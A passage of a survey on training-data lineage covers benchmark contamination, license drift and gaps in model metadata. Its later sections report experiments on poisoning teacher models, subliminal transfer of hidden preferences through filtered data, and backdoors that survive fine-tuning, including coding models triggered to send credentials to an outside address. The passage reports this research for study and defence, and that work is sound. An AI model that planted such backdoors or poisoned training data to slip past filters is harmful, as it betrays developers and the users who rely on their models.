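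The Omni-MATH benchmark entered Caco-1.3M indirectly, through DeepScaleR and Big-Math. Several of the dataset's creators also co-wrote the survey, so they were reporting a leak in their own dataset.

The percentages are shares of the benchmark, not of the training data. DeepScaleR contains 3,502 of the benchmark's problems, which make up nearly 9% of its roughly 40,000 records. Caco contains 1,672, nearly half as many, but they make up only about 0.13% of its 1.3 million records.

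Cleaning only one of Caco's two sources would not have removed the leak. The counts for DeepScaleR and Big-Math add up to more than 4,406, so at least 1,650 problems must be in both.

The exact search found 214 of the benchmark's problems in Fast-Math-R1-SFT but 122 in Light-R1, its only documented route to the benchmark. Either at least 92 of the problems came through a link missing from the graph, or Light-R1 contains them with slightly different wording that the search missed.

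The search almost certainly undercounts contamination in general, because dataset makers often reword problems. Li and colleagues report contamination from five benchmarks in 19 datasets but list measured shares for only 15. For some of the rest, the evidence is a documented path from benchmark to dataset. One path runs from TheoremQA, a test of university-level theorems, through four datasets to ScaleDiff-Math. The last of the four is DeepMath-103K, which its makers advertise as decontaminated. Such a path shows only that TheoremQA questions could have reached ScaleDiff-Math.

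In another branch from TheoremQA, Open-Platypus contains 564 of the test's 799 questions. OpenHermes-2.5, which used Open-Platypus, contains 498, and AM-Thinking, which used OpenHermes, contains 371. The study also found 811 of TruthfulQA's 817 questions in UltraFeedback, the source of the leaderboard trouble in 2023.

### Matching the data as well as the documents

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them*, relied much less on documentation. They collected 13 datasets for reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, along with five collections that those datasets drew on. In this form of post-training, a model attempts problems and gets a reward whenever a program confirms the answer.

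The team examined 30 to 50 records from each dataset by hand to separate the questions from the instructions around them. A program then turned each question into a hash, a short code that is the same for identical text, and checked the datasets in order of release to find where each question first appeared. For questions without an exact match, the team searched for others with a similar meaning and judged the candidates case by case. When too many questions remained unexplained, they looked for sources they had missed, added them and repeated the process.

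They traced 1,450,827 records to 20 original sources, with only 4,074 unmatched. Two of these sources, one of Chinese school problems and one of olympiad problems, account for 44% of the total. This supports the impression from the documentary graph that many datasets are variants of a few collections.

This method can find sources that a dataset's page does not mention. However, it can only identify sources that the team has collected, and the earliest copy they know of may not be the first. It is also laborious. Huang and colleagues had to read old papers to work out some of the nesting, and they could trace several branches back only to about 2014, partly because older papers and datasets are disappearing.

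They compared the training data with 14 mathematics benchmarks and found 36,148 leaked items, counting only matches with a similarity of at least 90%. They saw many more matches at around 80%, especially where somebody had turned a multiple-choice question into an open one. Many of the leaked items differ from the test question only in spacing or line breaks, so an exact search would miss them.

Similarity doesn't show which way the copying went, though. One of their examples is a puzzle about writing powers of two in nine cells. The version in Big-Math asks for a formula in n, and the version in the benchmark IMO-AnswerBench asks, in effect, for the formula's value when n is 40. Big-Math can't have copied the benchmark, because it came out in early 2025 and the benchmark came out that November. Both versions evidently go back to the same olympiad problem. A model that has learned the formula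 still has an unfair advantage, but excluding the benchmark from the training data would not have prevented this. In Angulo and colleagues' terms, this case is closer to derivative contamination than to direct contamination.

Both surveys found problems from Omni-MATH in DeepScaleR and Big-Math. They used different methods, so the leak is unlikely to be an artifact of either method.

Huang and colleagues also trained two sizes of model on DeepScaleR and on another dataset, with and without the leaked items. Removing the leaked items raised the average test score in all four comparisons, by between 0.2 and 1.7 points. They suggest that leaked items may be too noisy or too hard to learn much from. They don't report how much the results vary between repeated runs, so the smaller gains may be chance. Still, the experiment gives reason not to assume that every leak inflates scores.

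### Licenses that change along the way

The best-known early evidence that dataset records get lost comes from the Data Provenance Initiative, a group that traces the origins and terms of training data. *A large-scale audit of dataset licensing and attribution in AI* (2024), by Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, found that popular hosting sites often omitted datasets' licenses or stated them wrongly. A user could therefore follow the terms on the hosting page and still break the original ones. Other details probably get lost too, since a license is one of the few parts of a dataset's record that the next user may have a legal duty to pass on.

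Newer work finds the same kind of loss between models. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the metadata of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. A model's license differed from its parent's in 15% of the 320,065 cases where they could compare the two.

Laufer and colleagues ordered the 20 most common licenses so that 84% of the changes go in one direction, roughly from restrictive licenses to permissive ones. Google's license for its Gemma models, for example, restricts certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a derived model to include the agreement. When a Gemma derivative has a different license, it is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which has such terms. Laufer and colleagues suspect that developers' preference for openness outweighs any fear of enforcement. Habit may also play a part, since Apache and MIT are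 the most common licenses on the hub and an uploader who fills in the license field without thinking will tend to pick one of them.

Some licenses allow relicensing, so a changed license is not necessarily a violation. In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) looked for incompatible license combinations among 317,133 language models. They found conflicts in 34.8% of the license patterns they could trace. The most common conflict was a model that allowed commercial use although its parent did not.

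More than half of the license entries were empty, so the team trained a program to predict them from the models' tags and the names of settings in their configuration files. With the predictions included, the share of conflicts rose only slightly, to 36.8%. However, a predicted license does not give users permission if the owner never granted it.

The sample probably makes the hub look tidier than it is, because Ajibode and colleagues dropped every model without a task label, which removed half of their list, and then every model without a readable configuration file. The original list had 1,048,575 entries, exactly the number of rows that fit below the header of an Excel sheet. It may have been cut off there, though the match may be a coincidence.

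Both studies compare models only with other models, so their counts leave out conflicts between a model and its training data, such as a permissively licensed model trained on a dataset that forbids commercial use. They also leave out applications whose licenses drop the terms of the models inside them.

### The base_model field

Hugging Face records a model's parents mainly in the base_model field of the metadata on the model's page. Uploaders can name one or more parents there, and the hub uses the entries to draw family trees. In *modelDNA*, Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) counted 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026 and point out that the field is optional and that nobody verifies it. Hugging Face once organized volunteers to propose missing entries by hand.

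Bin Adil and Aamir report that over 60% of models document no parent, a figure they take from Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025). In *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues propose mapping every public model and the links between them. They estimate that over 60% of this map, which they call the Model Atlas, is unknown, mainly because uploaders do not name parents. Elsewhere in the paper, they write that fewer than 30% of models name a parent, which would leave over 70% that do not.

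Neither number is a count of hidden parents, because an empty parent field is correct for a model trained from scratch. Such models include the base models at the top of every family and many small exercises. For example, the hub snapshot that Ajibode and colleagues used has 48,168 reinforcement-learning models, such as programs that play simple games, and people usually train those from scratch.

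To estimate how many models with an empty parent field actually have a parent, researchers would have to investigate a random sample of them. Horwitz and colleagues filled in missing parents by hand, but only in the 800 largest families they had found. Models in large families are more likely than most to have a parent, so the result would not apply to the rest of the hub.

The surveys also disagree about how many models have a model card, the page that describes a model. Horwitz and colleagues report in one passage that over 60% of models have no card, and in another that over 50% have none. Laufer and colleagues, working a few months later, found cards for 67%. Some of those cards are only a few words long, and the shortest has 11 characters. The two teams may have treated nearly empty pages differently, but neither paper resolves the conflict.

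### The size and shape of model families

Well-documented model families can be large. Laufer and colleagues describe one that descends from IBM's Granite 3.1, with 147 models over five generations. Granite 3.1 has 18 direct children, 13 of them quantized copies and five of them fine-tuned models. All later generations descend from just two of the fine-tuned models.

Horwitz and colleagues measured how many steps each of about 314,000 models is from the model at the root of its family. Over 96% of image models are one step away, compared with 55% of language models, and more than 5% of language models are at least five steps away. Merging is also about 35 times as common among language models. The long chains in the leaderboard threads were therefore particular to language models. Someone who uses an image model can usually trace it to its origin in one step, provided the model's page names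 that origin.

Over 99% of quantized models have no recorded children, since people prefer to build on the more precise original. Model E in the invented chain is typical in having no children.

For half of the models with descendants, the descendants together have more downloads than the model itself. Many users of descendants never visit the parent model's page, so most of them would not see a warning there.

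Of the 33,870 models that others name as a source, 1,612 (nearly 5%) have had their pages deleted. The most prominent is Runway's Stable Diffusion 1.5, which 3,038 models still name as their parent. That count is a minimum for the number of descendants the withdrawal left in place, because it excludes models that name another copy or no parent, as well as models on other sites.

Model cards also get shorter with each generation. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent's card is on average about twice as long as its child's, and that about 30% of derived models have cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". Automatic entries are better than nothing when the software has the relevant information. Popular merging tools, for instance, typically write the parents' names into the card. Other automatic entries only appear informative. The most common entry for training data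 on the hub is "imagefolder", which is the name of a Hugging Face tool that loads pictures from any folder, not a dataset.

Template text may also explain an odd finding in the same study. Laufer and colleagues treat a model's metadata as its DNA and find that models fine-tuned from the same parent resemble each other more than they resemble the parent, which they interpret as evolution in a consistent direction. But they compared the models' descriptions, not their weights, and people who use the same software will get similar descriptions even if their models behave differently.

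### Errors in copied records

People also copy and build on lineage data, and errors can enter in the process. HuggingBench, a research dataset released in 2025, includes graphs of how models, datasets and applications on the hub are related. Researchers use it to test programs that recommend models to users. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (Podstawski, 2026) found that three of HuggingBench's four graphs attached almost every fact to the wrong item or to none.

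The cause was a mismatch in numbering. The model SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct is number 17166 in the list of items to recommend, but number 366541 in one of the graphs. The recommendation programs used the list's number to look up the model in that graph and found an unrelated demo application. In two of the graphs, the mismatch cut the items off from every recorded fine-tune, adapter, merge and quantization link between them.

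Each set of files had passed 34 routine checks because every number in it was valid. The original lineage records were fine, and the error appeared only when Podstawski compared the names that went with the numbers, which takes seconds. Correcting it improved every recommendation method that used the graphs, in one case by 73%, and reversed 10 of 27 comparisons between setups.

### Links that nobody wrote down

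A survey based on documentation can't find sources that the documentation omits. Li and colleagues acknowledge this about their graph, and it also applies to every count that relies on base_model. These totals are best read as the number of recorded links, with an unknown number missing.

The missing links are unlikely to be random. Most omissions are probably due to laziness, but someone who violated a dataset's license or copied a rival's model has a reason to hide it. The links that matter most in a dispute may therefore be the least likely to appear. Stricter rules for uploaders would do little to prevent deliberate omissions, and Horwitz and colleagues doubt that such rules would work at all. They compare documenting models to documenting code, which is widely recommended but rarely done.

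Comparing two datasets can recover some of what their documents leave out, as Huang and colleagues showed, but only when both are public and the text has not changed too much. Comparing weights can reveal an unnamed parent model. Neither method helps much with a teacher model like A in the invented chain, and Bin Adil and Aamir note that no test of weights can detect distillation.

A survey can omit a teacher model even when the model is well documented. Li and colleagues' graph contains only datasets, not the models that generated them. If a model generates both the questions and the answers, the resulting dataset has no earlier dataset to link to, so the graph shows it as an original source.

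## Experiments on what generated data passes from one model to another

The surveys mostly missed teacher models, because nothing in a generated answer identifies the model that wrote it. Researchers can avoid this problem by building both models themselves. They give a teacher a known fault, collect its answers, train a student on them and test the student for the same fault. They also train a second student on answers from a teacher without the fault, so that any difference between the students comes from the fault or from chance. This is better evidence of cause than a case report or a survey. But most of the models are small, and the researchers tend to pick faults that are easy to measure, such as a preference for owls.

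### Why ordinary poison seldom reaches generated data

Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, poisoned a series of teacher models and then searched the teachers' answers for the poisoned content. Each teacher was a language model with 8 billion weights, fine-tuned on 4,000 or 5,000 records, 2% of them poisoned. Some poisoned records disparaged Donald Trump, some gave the mathematical constant e as 3.14 (it is about 2.72), and some praised OpenAI as the best technology company. The team also tried five published methods of planting a backdoor.

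Most of the attacks worked on the teachers themselves. Those trained on the false value of e gave it in at least 84% of tests, and the backdoors worked more than 80% of the time in 13 of 15 tests. Yet Liang and colleagues report that less than 0.1% of the teachers' answers to general prompts contained poison. Their detailed results include higher figures, up to 0.45% for a backdoor and 1.1% for one version of the false constant, but even these are below the 2% in the teachers' training data.

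This is because a teacher with a bias about a politician shows it when a prompt concerns that politician, and few prompts do. The team counted relevant prompts in three public collections, which hold about 4.3 million prompts in total. In the four combinations of topic and collection they checked, the shares of relevant prompts were 0.09%, 0.23%, 0.24% and 0.00%.

A formula makes the consequence clearer. Let q be the share of prompts on the poisoned topic, r the rate of bad answers to those prompts, and u the rate of bad answers to unrelated prompts. The share of bad answers in the synthetic dataset is then

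c = q × r + (1 − q) × u

If q is 0.24%, r is 100% and u is zero, then c is 0.24%. An attacker can raise r, up to 100%, by poisoning more of the teacher's training data, but q depends on whoever chooses the prompts. For a backdoor, q is the share of prompts that contain the trigger, which is practically zero if the trigger is an odd phrase.

This is good news for anyone downstream, but the experiment is weaker evidence about students that train on millions of generated answers. In a training set like the team's, 0.1% is four or five records, whereas 0.24% of a collection of 939,343 prompts is about 2,250.

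### Poison that appears in unrelated answers

Liang and colleagues then designed poison to raise u. They put the unwanted statement inside otherwise ordinary answers on many subjects, and the teacher learned to produce it whatever the prompt was about. The share of generated answers that contained the statement rose to as much as 88% for the praise of OpenAI, 86% for the attack on Trump and 62% for the false constant. Versions that blended more smoothly into the surrounding text spread less, with shares of 58%, 23% and 14%.

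This poison also reached the students. In the teachers, it succeeded 27% to 78% of the time in the Trump test, depending on the version, and 89% to 100% of the time in nearly every test of the false constant. The team reports similar success rates in the students. In another experiment, they trained each new model on the previous model's answers for five generations. Ordinary poison lost most of its effect after the first generation, while the new kind remained effective and sometimes became more so.

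Some of the poisoned samples would be hard for a human reader to miss. One generated letter to a real estate agent breaks off to mention that people consider Trump a bad person. A simple detector that looks for sudden, unexpected text caught 87% of the samples in which the team had placed the statement at random, but only about 30% of those in which it was best blended. It also wrongly flagged 14% of clean samples. The share of answers counted as poisoned seems to include some harmless ones. One answer that this teacher's student would be trained on gives e as 3.14, then adds in the same sentence that 3.14 is actually the value of π.

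### A bias that grew in the student

An earlier experiment seems to contradict the finding that ordinary poison does not pass from teacher to student. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) added 25 poisoned records to a teacher's fine-tuning data, or 0.25% of the total. One of the biases was advertising, so a model asked to summarize an angry review of a glass product that had shattered would add a recommendation to try a shop called Gibble. When the team aimed a bias at a single task, the teacher gave biased answers to that task 69.4% of the time, and the student 76.9%.

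The team also tried to spread a bias to as many tasks as possible. On tasks that were new to the models, the student gave biased answers roughly 6 to 29 times as often as the teacher. The student's rate may still be low if the teacher's was very low.

The bias probably grows because the student trains on many more biased examples than the 25 the teacher trained on. If the student trains on 1,000 of the teacher's answers to the same task, about 694 of them are biased. Multiplying the share of bad records from step to step, as in the arithmetic of dilution, would therefore give far too low a figure here. The effect at the next step depends on how often the teacher gives bad answers to the prompts it receives, and training on a few bad records can make it do so frequently.

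The two experiments differ in what the attacker knows. Liang and colleagues assumed that the attacker can't control which prompts someone will later use to generate data. Chaudhari and colleagues assumed that the attacker can obtain a sample of the kind of prompts that person will use, though not the exact ones. This attacker can target a task that is certain to come up, which makes q large.

They also used different denominators, since the 69.4% is a share of the answers to one task and the figure of less than 0.1% is a share of all generated answers. If the attacked task supplied 1% of the prompts, biased answers would make up about 0.7% of the dataset. A curator who checked a random sample might easily conclude that the dataset was clean, but the student would still learn the bias on that task.

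Which assumption is more realistic depends on the chain. The surveys found that many open datasets reuse the same few collections of questions, so an attacker could make a good guess at the prompts in the next one. A company that writes its own prompts and keeps them private is harder for an outsider to target. But the attackers Chaudhari and colleagues consider are contractors hired to write training data, who may have a good idea of what a company is working on.

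### The owl experiment

In all these cases, someone could in principle find the bad answers by reading them. Cloud, Le and colleagues tried to rule that out in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), which *Nature* published in revised form in 2026. They gave a teacher a system prompt (a standing instruction that comes before the user's questions) telling it to love owls. They asked it to continue lists of numbers and discarded every reply that contained anything else. They then trained a student on about 10,000 of the remaining lists, without the system prompt.

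The student started as a copy of the same model, GPT-4.1 nano. It named the owl as its favorite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterward. Students trained on the output of a teacher without the instruction showed no such change. The team found the same effect with other animals, and when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning instead of numbers.

In a more worrying version, the teacher was a model that gave harmful advice because it had been trained on insecure code. The team also removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. The students still gave harmful answers more often than students of a normal teacher.

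This is worse for transitive trust than a teacher that recommends a brand of medicine, because a curator can find recommendations by looking for them but has no obvious reason to remove one list of numbers and keep another.

### The theorem about shared starting weights

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain the result. It applies to a teacher and a student that start from the same weights. After the teacher takes one small training step, a student that takes a small step to imitate the teacher's output, whatever that output is about, moves partly in the teacher's direction or at worst at right angles to it.

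A short calculation shows why. Call the shared starting weights θ₀, and let L be the loss on the teacher's own task. The teacher's step is Δ_T = −ε∇L(θ₀), where ∇L points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest and ε is a small positive number. Now give both models any input. Let J be the matrix that records how much a small change in each weight would change each output on that input. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ_T. To reduce the square of this difference, the student takes the step

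Δ_S = η JᵀJ Δ_T

Here η is the student's step size, and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. To compare the directions of the two steps, multiply them weight by weight and add up the results:

Δ_T · Δ_S = η |J Δ_T|² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. The effect on the teacher's own task follows directly:

∇L(θ₀) · Δ_S = −(η/ε) |J Δ_T|² ≤ 0

To a first approximation, the student's loss on that task falls or stays the same, even though the student has never seen an example of the task. If the student starts from different weights, its J is different, and its outputs also differ from the teacher's for reasons unrelated to Δ_T. The result is then no longer a square, so it can be positive or negative.

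The proof covers one small training step, while real training takes thousands. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes it as a local result, reliable only near the shared starting point. A teacher that has moved further from that point is easier to tell apart from the original model, which at first helps the student. But J also changes along the way, and the student may recover a smaller part of what the teacher learned.

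Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested subliminal learning over many training steps. They used a small network that classifies handwritten digits, with one output for each of the ten digits and three extra outputs that stand for nothing. The teacher learned the digits through the first ten outputs. The student started from the same random weights as the teacher and learned only to match its three extra outputs on images of random noise. Over 100 runs, the student then classified an average of 55% of real digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

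The student's steps pointed slightly toward better digit classification 78% of the time. The average cosine between the two directions was only 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. This small but persistent overlap explained the result. When the researchers subtracted the overlapping part from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student matched the three extra outputs as well as before.

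Subtraction isn't a practical defense because it requires knowing in advance which trait to remove. Kitkana and Arora also tried a published remedy that keeps the student close to the original model early in training, but accuracy fell only to 49%. They warn that their findings may not hold where the dominant effects are higher-order ones, which a calculation based only on the slope of the loss leaves out. The digit network is therefore best taken as showing that the theorem's mechanism can work over many steps.

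### Whether the student needs the same base model

The theorem shows that a shared starting point is enough for some transfer, but not that it is necessary. The belief that it is necessary came mainly from experiments in which Cloud and colleagues paired different models and found little effect. For example, Alibaba's Qwen acquired almost nothing from data that OpenAI's GPT-4o had generated. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) cites this work when it describes a shared base model as a requirement.

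If transfer requires a shared base model, a curator can avoid it by picking a teacher from a different model family. A lineage record that names both base models is enough to check this.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offered a reason why transfer should fail between families. A steering vector is a list of numbers added to a model's internal calculations to push its behavior in some direction, such as toward talking about cats. The team extracted vectors for ten traits from each of two models, Qwen and OLMo, an open model from AI2, and checked whether steering one model made the other's output easier to predict. Steering reliably made a model's own output easier to predict, but OLMo's vectors made Qwen's number lists harder to predict.

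This comparison measured how well a steered model predicts text. It did not involve training a student of one family on the other's numbers, so it is less direct evidence than people suggest when they cite it as a finding that traits do not pass between Qwen and OLMo.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained thousands of such students in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They used Pythia, a family of small research models. Because Pythia comes in several versions, they could change the starting weights, the order of the pretraining data, or both. They also paired Pythia with OLMo. They measured how much more likely each student was than a control student to name the teacher's favorite animal.

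| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points | 98.9 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points | 85.7 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points | 29.2 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points | 61.1 points |
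| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points | 44.8 points |
| Pythia paired with OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points | 18.9 points |

The teacher and student therefore don't need a shared starting point, even for lists of numbers. Among the pairs that differed in both respects, 5,010 students beat every control, and chance would rarely produce more than 586. But the usual effect is very small. The medians cover only the successful students, so the gap between 35.3 and 0.8 points understates the difference between a typical same-model student and a typical student of an unrelated teacher.

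The strongest transfer between different Pythia models also tended to come after long training that damaged the student's general language ability, and a developer would probably notice that damage. This was hardly a problem in the OLMo experiments, where the median gain fell from 9.6 points for the same model to 2.5 points for models with different starting weights and pretraining text, a much gentler drop than in Pythia.

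Tang and colleagues also found that some published Pythia variants that were supposed to have different starting weights actually shared them, so the team had to retrain two models. Anyone who trusted the labels could have mistaken ordinary transfer between models with the same starting weights for evidence that traits pass between models with different ones.

Transfer between families was more consistent when the student received the teacher's probabilities for each next word instead of finished text, occurring in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. This method gives the student more information than a published dataset does, because the probabilities cover every word in the vocabulary, including "bear" when the trait is a preference for bears. When the team left animal names out of the calculation, almost nothing passed from a Pythia model with 160 million weights to one with 410 million.

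### Preferences hidden in ordinary text

Ordinary prose transmits preferences between model families much better than numbers do. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) instructed teacher models to favor a target such as Catholicism, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom while giving short answers to a standard set of 52,000 prompts. They removed every answer that matched one of about 100 patterns associated with the target or in which a language model detected even slight favorable sentiment. They then trained student models from several families on the remaining answers.

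One teacher was Google's Gemma-3. After training on its answers, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B named Reagan in 74% of answers to questions about its favorites, and Qwen3-14B did so in 96%. For Catholicism, the figures were 40% for Llama and 12% for Qwen. When trained on answers from an uninstructed teacher, the same models scored zero on both. The strength of the effect varies widely, and the team could not predict it well.

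Filtering did little to stop it. Even when the team told a language model which target the teacher favored and how the attack worked, the model flagged at most 5.8% of the records. Rewording every answer with another model helped somewhat. GPT-4.1 named Catholicism 44% of the time after training on the reworded answers, compared with 64% when the team had instead removed a random tenth of the data.

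This is arguably a different phenomenon from the owl experiment, since prose can hint at a subject without naming it. One answer the filter caught, a list of things people forget when planning a party, included the British term "bin liners". Thousands of fainter hints may have remained. In the comments on the forum post *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, someone who does this kind of research suggests that every record nudges the student a little. On this view, prose nudges any model toward the target, while numbers do so only for models like the teacher. Draganov and colleagues consider a similar explanation but have not identified the features responsible. Their finding that open-ended prompts transmit more than factual ones fits this explanation, because a story leaves more room for hints than a temperature conversion.

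Dilution seems to weaken the effect. A set with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean records had about the same effect as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean, so the share of poisoned records mattered more than their number. The main experiments used data that came entirely from the instructed teacher. The effect should therefore be much weaker when such a dataset makes up a tenth of a larger mixture, although how much weaker would depend on what else is in the mixture.

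A preference can enter a dataset without anyone generating new text. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, took preference datasets, which pair a better answer with a worse one, and selected the records whose better answer a model favored more strongly when given a hidden instruction. A student trained on this selection tended to behave as if it had the instruction. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) repeats the procedure on a public dataset and reports that every student tested produced more flattery or more harmful answers than students trained on a random selection. The effect also appeared when the student was a different model from the one used to select the records.

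A lineage record would not reveal this. It would correctly describe the derived dataset as a filtered subset of a known one, and anyone who compared the two would find that every entry in the subset matched the original.

### Rival accounts of the mechanism

Researchers still disagree about how number lists carry a preference. One explanation is that particular numbers carry it. Zur and colleagues (2025) found that making a model more likely to produce "owl" can also make it more likely to produce "087", because the model's weights happen to link the two. Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found that the preference still transfers without such linked numbers, and that transfer depends mostly on a few positions in each list where teachers with different favorite animals would have written different numbers.

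Others think the link is a chance feature of the whole set of weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) tested this by adding random noise to a model's weights and using the noisy model as both teacher and student. If meaningless connections carry the preference, adding more of them through noise should increase transfer, and transfer did increase.

Blank and colleagues explain how the student picks up the teacher's preference in terms of steering vectors. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal calculations in roughly one direction, and training on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's in nearly the same direction. When the team removed this direction from the teacher while it generated the data, the effect almost disappeared. Removing the learned direction from a trained student eliminated more than half of the effect. The explanation also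 predicts which preferences will transfer. In Qwen, the vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not change the model's stated favorite animal, and students did not pick up those preferences from numbers either.

These accounts are partly compatible, since the student could learn a vector from a few positions in the lists. The theorem is more general than any of them and does not identify what carries the trait in a particular language model.

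Researchers disagree more sharply about whether the effect depends on training technique. Most of the experiments trained a low-rank adapter (LoRA) instead of updating all the weights. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to this method. It also reports that the preference fades or vanishes if the system prompt in the test differs from the one in training. Blank and colleagues likewise saw the effect only with adapters, and only with training algorithms that adjust the step size for each weight separately.

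Later experiments contradict both restrictions. Feng (2026), in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank, given the right learning rate and enough data*, found the effect in adapters of all sizes. Tang and colleagues found it when they updated all of a model's weights with the most basic training algorithm, which needed a much higher learning rate. The effect is therefore probably not an artifact of adapters. But it is sensitive to settings that developers choose for other reasons, so failing to reproduce it with one set of settings is weak evidence that a dataset is safe.

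Experiments differ on whether the order of the numbers matters. When Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers across all the lists, most of the effect disappeared, which suggested that the signal lay in the sequences. Tang and colleagues drew numbers at random, preserving only how often the teacher began a list with each number. These lists kept 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. A check of number frequencies might therefore expose a biased teacher in one model family and miss one in another.

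### What the student picks up

A student doesn't always acquire its teacher's trait. Amjith and colleagues trained students on numbers from a teacher instructed to hate cats. These students named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, nearly as often as students of a cat-loving teacher (42%) and far more often than the original model (8%). They had picked up the teacher's focus on cats but mostly not its dislike of them. The result was different for the color crimson. Students of a teacher that loved crimson named it as their favorite 65% of the time, compared with 3% for students of a teacher that hated it.

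Generated data can also strengthen a related trait in the student more than the original one. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave teachers a favorite color, city or animal and measured how the students' probabilities changed for 30 possible answers. Every student shared its teacher's base model. In 678 of 900 cases, the probability of some other answer rose more than that of the teacher's favorite. For instance, a teacher that favored emerald could raise the student's probability of naming green more than its probability of naming emerald.

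This makes the effect an imprecise tool for an attacker who wants a specific result. It also makes testing harder, because someone who learns that a teacher had a particular fault and checks the student only for that fault may find nothing, even though training on the teacher's answers changed the student.

### Model collapse

Generated data may also degrade models even when no teacher has a particular fault. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new generation on text from the one before. Unusual content disappeared first, and the later models produced repetitive nonsense. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that this setup discards the old data at every step, whereas people usually add new data to what they have. They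 proved that, for a simple statistical model, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if each dataset replaces the last, but never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times its first-generation value if the datasets accumulate. Their experiments with language models supported this result. Dohmatob and colleagues argued in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) that even a small share of poor synthetic data can prevent a model from improving as its dataset grows. Developers now use synthetic data at almost every stage of training, as Liang and colleagues note, and the general collapse that some people expected has not happened. The result from Shumailov and colleagues is still a warning against replacing all real data with unselected output, though few developers do this.

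## Experiments on backdoors after fine-tuning, merging and compression

A student model gets only data from its teacher, but the maker of B in the invented chain starts with C's weights, including any backdoor in them. To test whether a backdoor survives, researchers plant one in a model, then fine-tune, merge or compress the model as a downstream user would. They then measure the success rate, which is the percentage of the time that the trigger still works.

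Researchers have studied whether backdoors survive retraining since the attack was first described. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg planted a backdoor in a network that recognized American traffic signs, and it still caused errors after they retrained the network on Swedish signs. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) altered the weights of pretrained language models so that a rare string such as "cf" controlled the output even after fine-tuning. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write insecure code when given a certain cue and found that the behavior survived standard safety training, especially in larger models.

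*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) lists persistence as one of six measures of an attack, but *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports that most earlier work tested backdoors only at release. Published success rates were therefore usually measured on models that nobody had modified yet.

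### Fine-tuning on clean data

Clean data rarely contains the trigger, so it doesn't directly teach a model to ignore it. The backdoor fades mostly as a side effect, when training for other purposes changes weights that it relies on. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, describe this with one equation. Let L_b be the loss on the backdoor, which is low when the trigger works reliably, and L_c the loss on the user's clean data. After one small step of clean training, the backdoor loss is about

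L_b(θ) − η ∇L_b(θ) · ∇L_c(θ)

where θ stands for the weights and η is the step size. If the two gradients point in partly opposite directions, their product is negative, so the loss rises and the backdoor weakens. If they point in partly the same direction, clean training strengthens the backdoor. In the theorem about shared starting weights, the corresponding product could never be negative. Here it can, and it was negative in all three models that Zhan and colleagues backdoored in the ordinary way.

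The models were Qwen coding models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. When a certain comment appeared in the code they were working on, they sent a file of credentials to an outside address. At release, this backdoor had a 100% success rate. To imitate an unsuspecting developer, the team then fine-tuned each model for 3,000 updates on 5,000 clean records of programming work. They followed this with 150 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for fixing software bugs.

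| Model size | Ordinary backdoor, after fine-tuning | Ordinary backdoor, after reinforcement learning | Strengthened backdoor, after fine-tuning | Strengthened backdoor, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the ordinary backdoor's effect, and reinforcement learning barely changed what remained. More fine-tuning on the same data did not eliminate the effect from the 7-billion-parameter model. In a second test, where the trigger came early in the session, the 30-billion-parameter model's backdoor rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. That increase may be due to chance, since there were only 100 test cases.

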